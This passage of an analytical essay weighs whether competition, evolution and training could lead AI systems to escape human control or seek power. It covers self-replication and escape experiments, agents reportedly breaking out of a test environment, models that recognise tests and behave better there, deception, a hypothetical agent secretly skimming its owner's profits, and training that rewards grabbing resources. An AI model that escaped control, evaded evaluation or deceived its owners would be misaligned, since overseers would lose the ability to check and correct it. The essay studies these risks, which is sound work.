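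Not everyone agrees that domestication means human control. Lord, Larson and colleagues (2025) argue in *A universally applicable definition for domestication* that domestic species arose from more varied relationships than this idea allows, and that no existing definition consistently separates them from other species. House cats are a borderline case even by the usual standard, and the HumanProgress article counts them as only partly domesticated because most of them roam. A cat can sleep on its owner's bed every night and still choose its own mate. Similarly, people could find an AI system pleasant and useful long after they had stopped deciding how it multiplied.

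Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI could "go feral". They write that if superintelligent systems reproduced without supervision and competed to survive, the danger to human societies would be grave. They disagree with him about whether market competition already meets these conditions.

### Breeders and ecosystems

In April 2026, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a paper on "evolvable AI" in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They use the term for AI whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution. In their abstract, which The Living Library reprints, they distinguish a breeder scenario, in which people set the criteria for success and control reproduction, from an ecosystem scenario, in which selection arises from an open environment and control erodes.

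Researchers already routinely breed prompts by generating variants, testing them, keeping the best and repeating. Digital ecosystems have existed mainly as experiments on isolated computers. In the ecologist Tom Ray's program Tierra, pieces of code copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time. *Fundamental constraints to the logic of living systems* recounts that parasites appeared that needed other programs to reproduce, followed by parasites of those parasites.

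Müller and his co-authors think the milestone to watch for is AI's ability to evolve greater complexity, which may come before human-level intelligence. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* gives their example of the rabies virus, which manipulates mammals far more intelligent than itself. According to The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, they also mention cyanobacteria, which filled the atmosphere with oxygen and made much of the planet uninhabitable for earlier forms of life. On this view, a population that spreads efficiently and uses or spoils what others need can be dangerous without a drive to dominate.

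Their main objection to the comparison with domestic animals is that breeders select cattle for traits such as milk yield, which do not help cattle escape, while developers select AI for cognitive ability, which may help it escape. Boudry answered this in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, a version of which Quillette published as *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026). He writes that people have selected chess programs for strength for decades, yet programs that outplay every grandmaster are no harder to control than weak ones.

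The chess programs show that a system can be capable without wanting to dominate. But they can only move pieces on a board, whereas general AI systems can write code, find security flaws and persuade people. A system with these skills is safe if it has no inclination to misuse them, just as a strong dog is safe if it is gentle. The more skilled the system becomes, the more harm it could do if that inclination changed.

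The April paper also argues that AI has no single breeder. Anyone can copy and modify a model whose weights are public, and users, hobbyists and competitors all influence which versions spread. Boudry replies that most domestication had no single breeder either. Thousands of people bred dogs and medieval crops for their own purposes, often without thinking about it. He adds that one type should be less likely to take over when different breeders select for different traits.

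Breeders want different things, which is a good objection to any argument that ends in uniformity. The objection fails only for traits that almost every breeder rewards. Dog breeders wanted everything from lapdogs to wolfhounds, but the owners of AI agents may nearly all want agents that get results and win resources for them. A trait that helps with most tasks could then spread across otherwise different lines of agents. So instrumental convergence could apply to what customers choose, even if no AI seeks power on its own behalf.

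Some breeders also select for harmful traits. A company may select a model for docility, but a platform that uses it may select versions that hold people's attention, and criminals may select versions that evade detection. Boudry accepts this and compares it to tobacco companies designing addictive cigarettes, but he insists that the harm comes from human intentions, not blind evolution. He is right about the cause, but this offers limited comfort. If criminals breed agents that are good at hiding and raising money, and later lose control of them, those agents will already have the traits they need to survive on their own.

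### Does fighting escape make it worse?

Müller and his co-authors argue that any imperfect attempt to control evolving AI will select for the ability to evade it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Boudry agrees, and thinks it plausible that some AI systems will eventually go feral, by accident or by design. It is less clear what follows from this.

Suppose a million unwanted copies of a program are running on other people's computers, and a hundred of them are hard to detect. Each clean-up removes 99 per cent of the ordinary copies but only half of the hidden ones. After three clean-ups, about one ordinary copy and a dozen hidden ones remain. The hidden copies' share has risen from one in ten thousand to more than nine in ten, as in the antibiotic comparison, but the whole population has nearly vanished. It recovers only if the hidden copies more than double between clean-ups.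 Imperfect control therefore always favours copies that can evade it, but it fails only if those copies reproduce fast enough to replace the ones removed.

Boudry expects an arms race without a final winner. He notes that malware and its opponents have competed for decades without a real catastrophe, and that parasites rarely exterminate their hosts. But a parasite that kills every host dies too, and an AI population that could maintain its own computers and power supply would not have that reason for restraint. Early humans, who drove several large mammals to extinction, are a better comparison, and Boudry mentions them as an exception. He replies that those animals could not match human intelligence, whereas feral AIs would face domesticated AIs on our side. That defence requires the domesticated AIs to be numerous, capable and loyal.

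A reader of Boudry's essay added that feral animals keep some of the traits they were bred for. Feral dogs may be more aggressive than pets, but they still wag their tails and are more likely to lick people than bite them. AI that people had bred for docility might also keep much of it after escaping. That would give people time to respond, though less if AI generations are short.

### The letter and the reply

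Boudry condensed his case into a letter, "Domesticated, not feral", which PNAS published in July 2026 alongside *Reply to Boudry* by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026). They maintain that even breeding can go wrong. People can judge a complicated AI system only by its behaviour, as breeders judge an animal by its visible traits, so rare catastrophic failures are hard to find.

If a model does something disastrous once in a million tasks, a test of ten thousand tasks has a 99 per cent chance of missing the problem. If customers then give the model a billion tasks a day, the disaster will happen about a thousand times a day. Boudry points out in a later essay, *What Does AI Want?*, that breeders knew nothing of genetics for thousands of years and still domesticated dogs. But a dog with a hidden flaw can bite only the people near it, while a model's hidden flaw is present in every copy.

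Müller and colleagues also think that deceptive AI could gain leverage over people and use it to acquire further abilities, including the ability to reproduce with heritable variation. Boudry replies that language models only appear to deceive, because they continue stories as human writers would. In biology, deception helps the deceiver reproduce, but fooling people does not determine whether a deployed model is copied. He quotes the AI researcher Eric Drexler, who holds that selection in machine learning acts on "parameters, architectures, and training procedures", not on whole systems trying to survive.

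This is probably true of one conversation but doubtful for a product. Hendrycks lists merely *appearing* useful among the traits that could help an AI system spread. If customers prefer a model that hides its mistakes, the company sells more of it and has a reason to build the next version the same way. Boudry argues more convincingly that companies retrain models when they discover deceptive behaviour, so getting caught lowers a system's fitness. But companies can respond only to the deception they find, so the deception they miss stays in the population.

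Müller and colleagues cite two kinds of experiment as evidence that the threat is close. In some, AI systems copied themselves without being explicitly told to, and in others, models broke into computers and installed copies there. They acknowledge that evolution did not produce these abilities, but think the abilities allow a move to the ecosystem scenario. Their April paper had stated that known agents were not capable of full self-replication. That statement is compatible with the experiments if full self-replication includes finding computing resources, paying for or stealing them, and continuing to run without help.

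The April paper also described some current methods as "edging closer" to an ecosystem. Its most striking example was the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which coding agents rewrite themselves and the more successful versions produce further versions. Boudry objects that success depends largely on two sets of programming problems that people selected. The agents help create the variation, but people still decide what counts as fit, which makes this a breeder scenario by the definitions both sides accept.

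Müller and colleagues also appeal to the precautionary principle, arguing that when some experts fear the collapse of society, governments should prepare for the worst outcome. Boudry replies that caution can do harm too, and cites opposition to nuclear power and genetically modified rice. This disagreement is about how to act under uncertainty, so it would remain even if both sides agreed on how far AI had moved towards an ecosystem.

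### Systems without drives

Some critics think the evolutionary argument rests on a misunderstanding of what AI systems are. Boudry distinguishes two meanings of "goal". Animals have drives that persist in every situation, including a deep urge to preserve themselves. AI systems have narrow targets that depend on the context, and they do nothing when nobody asks them for anything.

The systems theorist Francis Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, explains that a living thing has to keep rebuilding itself from food and other resources or it dies. A thirsty animal therefore looks for water, whereas a river does nothing to refill itself in a drought. Animals have also evolved internal mechanisms that reject bad choices before natural selection does. For example, an animal that spits out a bitter berry rejects a dangerous choice before the poison can kill it. Language models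 produce outputs for other people and take their goals from users' prompts, so Heylighen concludes that they lack the motives for self-preservation, dominance and competition that stories of AI catastrophe assume.

This explains well why today's models need not resemble animals, but it does not show that their descendants won't. The first self-copying molecules had no drives either. If AI systems began to reproduce in an open environment, those that happened to protect themselves would leave more copies, and something like a drive could develop. The convergence argument does not require a drive in Heylighen's sense, because selection depends on what a system does, regardless of why.

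Heylighen also rejects instrumental convergence, arguing that no physical computer could work out the value of every possible outcome in an open world. This argument counts against agents that optimise perfectly, but not against those that follow rough rules, as people do when they seek money or office without calculating every consequence.

### A small corner of the possible designs

There is also reason to doubt premise 1. One contributor to LessWrong argues that the first superintelligence will probably be a recognisable descendant of Claude or ChatGPT. Training a leading model costs so much that only a few companies can do it, and each builds on what worked before. The most intelligent model may need ten times as much computing power as the tenth most intelligent. Weaker models are unlikely to take control while stronger ones exist, and many of them imitate the leaders anyway. The contributor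 concedes that if many equally intelligent agents, drawn at random from all possible designs, had to fight for scarce resources, the ruthless ones would probably win, but nobody is developing AI that way.

If this is right, the character of a few early systems matters more than selection among many. But those systems could have bad goals, and the contributor admits that humanity might lose at the outset. With so few designs, one hidden flaw could also affect most of the world's AI.

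Less variation slows selection but doesn't stop it, since a smaller advantage just takes longer to spread. Varying a model's weights is expensive, but anyone can write a new prompt or give an existing model new tools and a memory, and thousands of agents that run on the same model may behave quite differently. The LessWrong contributor therefore worries about agents with virus-like prompts, or models that keep learning, if people release them on the internet or give them money to invest.

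### Signs of a move into the wild

The distinction between breeding and an ecosystem is useful only if somebody can tell when one is turning into the other. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose to check an AI system and its surroundings for five properties:

- It can create new copies or instances of itself.
- Its prompts, memories, tools or code persist in later versions.
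- Something produces variation, such as rewriting, fine-tuning or merging models.
- Some pressure, such as rewards, sales or the need to avoid detection, favours certain versions.
- It has access to an environment through browsers, cloud services, robots or other means.

They summarise the test as "Can this system become a lineage?" To answer this, they propose that developers record which prompts, memories and modified models descend from which.

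A system could pass this test by having all five properties and still be bred by people. For example, a company could let agents copy and rewrite themselves, then delete all but the most obedient each evening. To detect an ecosystem, observers would also need to know whether people's choices still determine which versions multiply. The clearest sign would be a family of agents that keeps growing although nobody wants to run it, and whose later members survive better than earlier ones because of changes they inherited.

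Suppose investigators find thousands of agents on hijacked servers and learn from records of the agents' ancestry that those paying for computing time through fraud have gradually replaced the rest. If a criminal gang has been choosing the most profitable versions and sending out updates, the gang is breeding the agents, and arresting its members would stop the improvement. If the gang disappeared a year ago and the agents have kept improving, natural selection is now driving the improvement.

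A single escape is weaker evidence. According to a reader of Boudry's later essay, agents running on OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The reader said they also moved their control system between public services over a weekend without human help. In Rana and Singh's terms, the agents had access to an environment and some ability to start new instances, but the reader did not describe any descendants that inherited different traits and competed with one another.

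An ecosystem can also start without a long history in the wild. Boudry stresses that the virus behind COVID-19 came from a lineage with an immensely long history of natural selection, while people have controlled AI throughout its existence. Rainey's discussion of transmissible cancers suggests a different precedent. A dog's body strictly controls its cells, but one line of tumour cells escaped that control and now passes from dog to dog, gathering mutations as an independent population. The tumour could reproduce because every dog cell already contained the machinery for growth and division. An escaped AI system would need some equivalent, which it might assemble from public code and rented computers.

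## Are the people who choose AI systems free to choose safe ones?

Boudry's comparison of AI with dogs depends on people deciding which systems multiply. But those people also compete with one another, and a breeder who loses money on every litter eventually stops breeding. Even if people make every decision, competition can determine who remains in a position to decide. Suppose two companies sell AI agents. One tests each new model for three months, and the other releases its models immediately. If customers always buy the newest model, the cautious company loses revenue, then investors and engineers, and after some years its rival chooses most of the world's AI.

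Competition pushes developers away from safe AI systems only if caution costs them more than it earns. Even then, this pressure supports the argument that power-seeking agents will come to dominate only if careless developers end up with AI that seeks power, and they might instead end up with AI that is merely unreliable.

### A race between developers

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between several teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions make a team less likely to win. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

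A working AI is worth 1 to the team that built it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everybody. If a rival's AI works, a team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards its rivals. A team doesn't care who wins when e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e is 1.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included, and that all n teams choose the same s. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is worth se more to it than letting a rival win, so the cut gains it εse/μ. The cut also makes its AI more dangerous, but this matters only if the team wins, which happens one time in n, so the cut costs it ε/n. Teams keep cutting until the gain no longer exceeds the cost, at

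s = μ/(en),

or they take full precautions if this comes to 1 or more.

With μ and e both equal to 1, each team chooses a safety level of 1/2 in a race between two teams, 1/5 in a race between five and 1/10 in a race between ten, so the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 80 to 90 per cent. When there are more rivals, each team is less likely to build the AI and so worries less about its safety, but cutting safety improves the team's chance of winning by as much as before.

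By the same formula, all the teams take full precautions if skill matters much more than cutting corners, so that μ is at least en. Reducing enmity, e, to 1/2 also makes the race between two teams completely safe and lowers the risk with five teams from 80 to 60 per cent.

The risk can rise when teams learn their own capability. For two bitter rivals, it rises from a half to two thirds, because a team that knows it is weak gambles more. But even in this model, which was designed to study a race to the bottom, adding rivals can reduce the risk when skill matters a lot. With μ = 6 and e = 1/2, the risk is about 2 per cent with two teams that know their own capability and 0.5 per cent with five, because a weak team seldom beats four others.

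### When caution sells

Armstrong and colleagues leave out customers, who can reduce the disadvantage of being cautious. Few companies would buy an agent that sometimes deletes their files, so a developer that prevents this may gain sales. If these sales make up for part of the lead lost to precautions, and a team's score is c − ks with k less than 1, the same reasoning gives s = μ/(ken). Five bitter rivals with μ = 1, who chose a safety of 1/5 before, take full precautions if k is 1/5, even though precautions still lower their scores.

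Liability can have a similar effect. If the winner has to pay damages of L after a disaster, teams choose

s = [L + μ(1 + L)/n]/(e + L),

up to a maximum of 1. For the same five rivals, damages equal to the value of the prize raise safety from 0.2 to 0.7. But a company cannot pay more than it owns, and after a disaster that killed everyone there would be nobody to sue. Liability therefore discourages ordinary accidents much better than it discourages the catastrophes that most worry people in this debate.

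Customers pay mainly for safety they can see and that protects them. A company benefits if its AI agent refuses to delete the company's files, but it may gain nothing if the agent also refuses to help a stranger design a weapon. Developers who select for what customers reward could therefore produce AI that is very reliable for customers but dangerous to everyone else.

### A process without a culprit

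The race model has a few teams that each know what they are doing. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch describes a more diffuse kind of process, which tends towards the same outcome whoever carries out each step. Critch gives the example of a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, and it makes little difference who walks in front.

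In Critch's main story, software that helps managers run companies works so well that it replaces most of the managers, and companies that don't use it fall behind. Automated companies in mining, construction and manufacturing increasingly trade with one another, until together they can make everything they need. They sell people wonderful goods at very low prices, so it is hard to prove in court that they have done harm. Board members no longer know whether their companies are serving people or only keeping them content. By the time everyone agrees that something has gone wrong, people depend on the companies too much to stop them. Production eventually uses up the farmland, water and oxygen that people need to live.

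In other versions, engineers lose their jobs before managers do, or banks automate to keep up. Some governments demand detailed reports from the companies, but others relax their rules to attract business, so the strict countries have to relax theirs too or fall behind. Every version ends the same way because the pressure to produce is the same. If Critch is right, persuading one company to behave better would achieve little, since another would take over its role. Critch proposes reducing the pressure, as well as giving AI systems strong preferences against harming people.

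Several readers objected that the AI systems in these stories fail to do what their owners want, which is the familiar problem of misaligned AI. One pointed out that competition may force companies to invest as efficiently as possible but doesn't determine what happens to the proceeds. A company whose AI works for its shareholders can grow as fast as any other and still pay them, much as fund C could grow as fast as fund A and still build hospitals later. A loyal automated chief executive would also presumably warn the board if everyone were heading for disaster.

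In Critch's scenario, a machine runs a company as chief executive and at first consults the board regularly. The meetings slow the company down, so the board cancels more and more of them, although every board wishes that other companies' boards would stop doing the same. The machine always obeys its instructions, but with fewer meetings it makes more decisions that the board would have disliked. Critch worries that small losses of control multiply. If each step preserves 99.99 per cent of the owners' control, practically none remains after a million steps.

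The multiplication is correct, but it applies only if nobody corrects losses. Owners who check the results once a year and change the instructions can prevent small errors from accumulating, and an annual check slows a company very little. Critch's story therefore works only if owners cannot judge the results, or know that they are bad but cannot agree with other owners to stop. Critch regards it as a failure of bargaining. He also acknowledges that industries differ, and that companies in some industries have competed to be safer.

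### Needing people less

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give a reason why owners, voters and customers might lose the ability to correct anything. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well today largely because they need people. Consumers account for about 70 per cent of spending in the American economy, and workers receive about 60 per cent of national income. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and even a dictator needs police who will obey orders. Ideas need people to believe them and pass them on, so a creed that kills its believers tends to die out.

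AI could remove this dependence without seeking power. Companies that insist on human approval for every decision lose business to those that don't. People who earn less also have less influence as customers, as in Alexander's argument about wages. A government funded by taxes on AI companies has less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to states funded by oil revenue, which often give little attention to their populations. Automated police and soldiers would also make it harder for citizens to threaten revolt. And once AI systems write, choose and distribute most culture, an idea can spread even if it ruins the people who hold it.

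Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one institution to correct another moves the problem elsewhere. For example, if a government taxed AI profits and gave the money to people who had lost their jobs, citizens would rely for their income on a government that no longer needed their taxes. Rich companies could also use their money to influence elections and public opinion.

People could be disempowered in relative or absolute terms. In relative disempowerment, they live comfortably but have a shrinking influence over an enormous economy. In absolute disempowerment, they cannot afford land, energy or food because AI systems can use the same resources more profitably. Ordinary competition for efficiency could cause relative disempowerment, but absolute disempowerment also requires that people lose the property and legal rights that would let them buy or claim what they need.

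In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, the AI researcher Tom Davidson argues that competition gives people no reason to let AI systems own anything. If human labour becomes worthless, income will go to the humans who own the machines. Someone who lets an AI invest without supervision can still keep all the profits. Even if AI systems did earn wages, people could quickly create more of them, which might drive wages down to the cost of running the systems, and governments could tax whatever was left. Davidson therefore expects extreme inequality between people, not the disempowerment of everybody, unless AI is misaligned. He guesses that the loss of all human control despite aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

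Davidson also asks who would lose control. A few dozen people run the leading governments and AI companies. If they had truthful and very intelligent advisers, they would foresee their own downfall, and a group that small could probably agree to prevent it. One of the paper's authors replied that most AI will work for institutions, not individuals, and that institutions serve people less faithfully than they seem to. An AI that does exactly what a ministry or corporation rewards may therefore not serve anyone in particular.

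To test this objection, Davidson builds the strongest case he can for the paper. He imagines about twenty leading AI companies and hundreds of smaller ones that adapt their models. People who give slightly misaligned AI more freedom get ahead of those who don't, and they come to believe whatever justifies it, for example that machines deserve a share of the future or that nobody should plan twenty years ahead. They also choose AI advisers that play down the danger. People who want the truth use AI less and found fewer companies, so their share of wealth shrinks. Davidson found this scenario more convincing than he expected. In it, competition selects which people choose AI systems, and it does so through beliefs as well as money.

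In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Jedlička objects that such scenarios leave out politics, because every feedback in them makes matters worse, as though nobody would notice and fight back. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on the use of AI. Jedlička adds that AI threatens highly skilled professionals, who may organise better than the textile workers did, and that Europe, China and the United States will probably follow different paths.

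People seem likely to resist, but it is less clear that they would succeed. Jedlička admits that the machine-breakers' direct effect was often short-lived. Strikes work because employers need the strikers. AI would reduce that need, so resistance has its best chance early, while people still have work to withhold. Differences between countries could also help, because not every country would make the same mistakes, but those differences also supply variation for selection to act on. If the countries that protect workers grow more slowly, they face the same pressure as the strict governments in Critch's story.

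### What buyers chose in 2026

Recent purchases give some evidence of what companies want from AI. In November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and another US House committee published an investigation into American companies that use Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. The committees found that startups and very large firms are adopting these models because they are cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the best American ones. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the investigation focused on Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which owns the coding tool Cursor.

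According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), Airbnb's adapted Chinese models help with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and summarise roughly 250,000 customer-support cases and calls. DoorDash has approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models, counting only those on which it spent at least $5,000. It estimates that replacing one of them, which is built into a larger system, could take six months.

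The committees consider this a danger to national security. They warn that Chinese models may behave in ways that ordinary tests miss, and that people can remove a model's safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. The companies took precautions against some risks to themselves. Airbnb, for example, runs its models on servers in the United States, which makes it much less likely that customers' data will reach China. But an individual buyer has little reason to worry about what criminals might do with the same model, or about the country's dependence on Chinese suppliers.

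These purchases are good evidence that price matters and that buyers discount harm to others, but weak evidence that buyers favour power-seeking AI. Adaptability, one of the qualities that attracted buyers, gives the owner more control over what the model does. None of the three reasons the committees found requires a model to resist its owner or gain anything for itself.

### What developers did

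Developers sometimes give up revenue for safety. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, an American company judged in the spring of 2026 that a model called Mythos Preview was too dangerous for general release. Five months later, an American developer reported that an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview. Holding back Mythos Preview did not keep this ability from the public for long, although the delay may have given people time to repair some of their systems.

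That comparison also supports the opposite conclusion. The committees say that Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts to collect answers from leading American models and copy their abilities. If so, the followers' progress depends partly on the leaders', and a leader that slowed down would slow its rivals too. In the race model, by contrast, each team's capability is independent of the others', so a cautious team only helps its rivals win.

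The leaders of AI companies say they would like to slow down together. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace of development, and *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* (Isaac, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed. More than a thousand AI workers had petitioned the American government for regulation, according to *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (The Straits Times, 2026). Such statements are easy to make, and a company can gain by urging restraint on its rivals, but they are what one would expect from people who believe that stopping alone would only put somebody else in front.

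Stopping may also set a company back further than it used to. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises an eleven-week study by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, of whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR found that Anthropic's models are improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributes some 80 per cent of the acceleration to help from AI. At that speed, a company that delays for a month loses about twice as much progress as it once would have. The findings also support premise 2 as applied to developers, since a company with better AI can use it to improve its AI further.

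The size of the effect is uncertain. Different ways of analysing the tests give accelerations between 1.1 and 2.9 times, and the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. The study began before Amodei's appeal and ended in October, so it does not show whether the appeal changed anything.

The study also gives mixed evidence about openness. Anthropic let outsiders examine unpublished data and interview about fifteen employees. But METR reports in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that the company removed most of the evidence METR found most informative before publication, on the ground that it could speed up other developers. Secrecy about capabilities can make everyone safer in the race model, but in practice it also prevents customers and governments from checking a company's claims. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated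 R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Even a developer that wants safer models may find it hard to select them. Suppose it tests an old and a new version of a model by giving each the same chance to attack somebody else's software. The new version attacks less, but it also remarks more often that the situation looks like a test.

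That complication could explain the whole improvement. Suppose neither version ever attacks when it recognises a test, and both attack 40 per cent of the time otherwise. If the old version recognises the test in a fifth of runs, it attacks in 32 per cent of all runs. If the new version recognises the test in four fifths of runs, it attacks in only 8 per cent, although it is no safer in real use. The lower attack rate alone therefore cannot show that the new version is better behaved, though it may be. Developers who keep the models with the best test results could be selecting for good conduct, skill at recognising tests, or both.

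### What customers reward and what the argument needs

The convergence argument depends on competition favouring systems that put more into gaining power. Customers reward several things that are related to gaining power but different from it.

| What customers reward | What this favours directly | What else would have to happen for AI to gain power |
|---|---|---|
| Low prices | Cheap models and less testing | Careless development produces AI that seeks power |
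| Adaptability | Models that owners can redirect | Owners direct models to gain power and then lose control of them |
| Good results | Agents that win money and customers for their owners | The agents keep some of the gains or decide how to use them |
| Speed | Agents that act without waiting for approval | Owners can no longer judge or reverse what the agents do |

An agent that bargains ruthlessly for its owner pursues power, but the owner gets it. If companies with such agents outgrow the rest, ruthless companies with obedient AI will rule, which would fit Davidson's prediction of extreme inequality. AI systems would take control only if they began to keep the power they won, or if their owners gradually lost the ability to direct them, as Kulveit and colleagues fear.

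Customers might choose disloyal agents without wanting disloyalty. Suppose a loyal agent earns its owner 10 per cent a year, while a more capable one earns 12 per cent and secretly keeps 1 per cent for itself. The owner receives 11 per cent from the second agent and so prefers it. Other owners do the same, and the disloyal agent spreads and accumulates resources of its own.

Stealing works only while no loyal agent is equally capable. An agent that earned 12 per cent and kept nothing would replace the thief, even if no owner discovered the theft. So customers' choices can favour loyalty or power-seeking, depending on which agents developers can offer. If the training that makes agents more capable also makes them more inclined to seek power, customers who want only better results will get more power-seeking too.

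## Does training itself favour power-seeking?

Developers train a model rather than writing its behaviour line by line. They start with a network of adjustable numbers and run a procedure that strengthens whatever scores well. Training is therefore also a form of selection, but it acts on patterns of behaviour inside one model, whereas markets act on whole products. If training happens to strengthen patterns that gain power, the most capable models may also be the most power-seeking, even if no developer or customer wanted that.

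### Selection inside one model

The Price equation, which Hendrycks applied to populations of AIs, also describes a single training run. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) derives it for language models. The population is all the responses a model might give to a set of prompts, each weighted by its probability. A training step makes some responses more likely and others less likely, and w is a response's new probability divided by its old one.

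If a reader can judge the trait from the text alone, only the selection term of the equation remains, because a flattering answer is equally flattering whichever version of the model produced it. The trait's average then changes by the covariance between w and the trait. Suppose 40 per cent of responses are flattering, and one training step makes each of them 1.2 times as likely. The covariance is 0.4 × 1.2 − 0.4 = 0.08, so the flattering share rises to 48 per cent.

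This can happen even if the grader, meaning whatever scores the responses, doesn't reward flattery, as long as flattering responses tend to have something else that it does reward. Soubki and colleagues call this trait hitchhiking, and they demonstrated it with a small language model. They gave the model sums with four answers to choose from, along with an answer that "another person" had suggested, and rewarded the model only for correct answers. The suggestion was right between 10 and 90 per cent of the time, depending on the run. They then measured how much more often the model chose a particular wrong answer when somebody had suggested it.

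Models trained with suggestions that were right at least half the time ended up following almost every wrong suggestion. This is because a model that cannot do the sum gets a quarter of the answers right by guessing, but half by copying suggestions that are right half the time. The covariances, added up over the run, closely matched the measured change.

Power-seeking could spread in the same way. If an agent succeeds more often when it starts by collecting passwords, training will strengthen that habit, even if the grader looks only at the finished work. If collecting passwords wastes time or lowers the agent's score, training will weaken it. The equation has no bias towards power, so whether training favours power-seeking depends on the tasks and the graders. It also depends on what the model already does, which is premise 1 applied to the inside of a model. In a simulation with 512 prompts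 and sixteen possible responses to each, Soubki and colleagues found that a trait which none of the responses showed could not spread, however strongly it would have correlated with reward.

### Predicting text

A language model first learns to predict the next word in documents that people have written. Suppose one document contains the sentence "The treasurer locked the door and counted the money." After the model has seen "The treasurer", training compares its prediction with "locked" and adjusts the network to make that word more likely. The model's predictions do not change the document, and training never gives one prediction credit for making the next one easier. This training therefore does not reward the model for making the story repetitive and easier to predict, or for any other influence over the world.

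Researchers sometimes call such a model a simulator, because it continues a text as a likely author would. A simulator can still produce power-seeking behaviour. If the prompt calls for a tyrant, it will write a tyrant's orders, and those orders could do real damage if the model is connected to a bank account. But how much power-seeking it shows depends on the texts it learned from and the character the prompt evokes, not on how useful power is.

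Developers can change those texts. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that how training documents describe AI affects how well the resulting model behaves, so these descriptions are partly self-fulfilling. Later training weakened this effect but did not remove it.

### Rewarding results

After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks, and training strengthens whatever it did in the attempts that scored well, so an action gets credit for its effects.

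Suppose a model attempts the same programming task eight times. In four attempts it first logs in to a more powerful server, and three of these succeed. In the other four it goes straight to work, and only one succeeds. A common training method compares each attempt with the group average, which is one half, so a success scores +1/2 and a failure −1/2. Training applies this score to every step in the attempt. The scores for logging in first total 3 × 1/2 − 1/2 = +1, and those for going straight to work total −1. Training therefore begins to teach the model to secure resources before it starts a task, although the grader checked only whether the program worked.

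More generally, reinforcement learning credits an action at step t with

G(t) = r(t) + γ r(t+1) + γ² r(t+2) + …,

where r is the reward at each step and γ is the weight given to the next step's reward. If γ is 0.9, a reward ten steps later counts about a third as much as an immediate one, and a reward a hundred steps later counts for almost nothing. But developers of language models usually give a single reward at the end of a task and credit all of it to every step. An action that pays off only after a thousand steps can then get full credit.

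One contributor to LessWrong argues that longer tasks will turn language models into consequentialist agents. Fixed rules are good enough for a single-step task, where an action is simply right or wrong, but in a task with a thousand steps, nearly everything the model does matters only because of what it leads to. The "feedback gap" hypothesis similarly links agency to the distance between an action and the feedback on it. The LessWrong contributor also points to the share of computing power that developers spend on reinforcement learning instead of prediction, and to how much general problem-solving the tasks require, since a model that has to work out new solutions in many settings is more likely to carry that habit over to others.

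On this view, today's models are still largely simulators, which gives some protection against power-seeking. They learn to imitate human characters before they learn to pursue results, and learning to predict seems to shape them more than later reinforcement learning does. A decent character also rarely makes a model worse at mathematics, so reinforcement learning puts little pressure on the model to lose it. The contributor expects competition to end this protection, because agents that pursue long-term results are good at making money and at improving AI. A laboratory that refuses to train them may lose its lead to one that does.

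The argument is convincing about consequentialism but less so about power. In most training tasks, the server, the passwords and any money disappear when an attempt ends. Gaining resources helps within a task but does not compound from one task to the next, so premise 2 is largely false of the training itself. An agent trained on week-long projects has learned to get what it needs for a week. Whether it would go on accumulating resources for years depends on how its habits extend to situations it never met in training.

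Developers can also penalise how an agent gets its results, for example by taking off marks if it logs in to a server without permission. *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* argues that such penalties will eventually fail if graders judge only behaviour. These graders can punish only the violations they detect, so they give equal marks to an agent that never breaks the rules and one that breaks them only when nobody can find out. The essay is mainly about a hypothetical brain-like AI, but extends its conclusion to future language models if their competence comes overwhelmingly from reinforcement learning. The weakness it identifies is real, but if both agents get equal marks, training doesn't favour the secret rule-breaker either, unless breaking the rules also improves its results.

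### Reward, deployment and power

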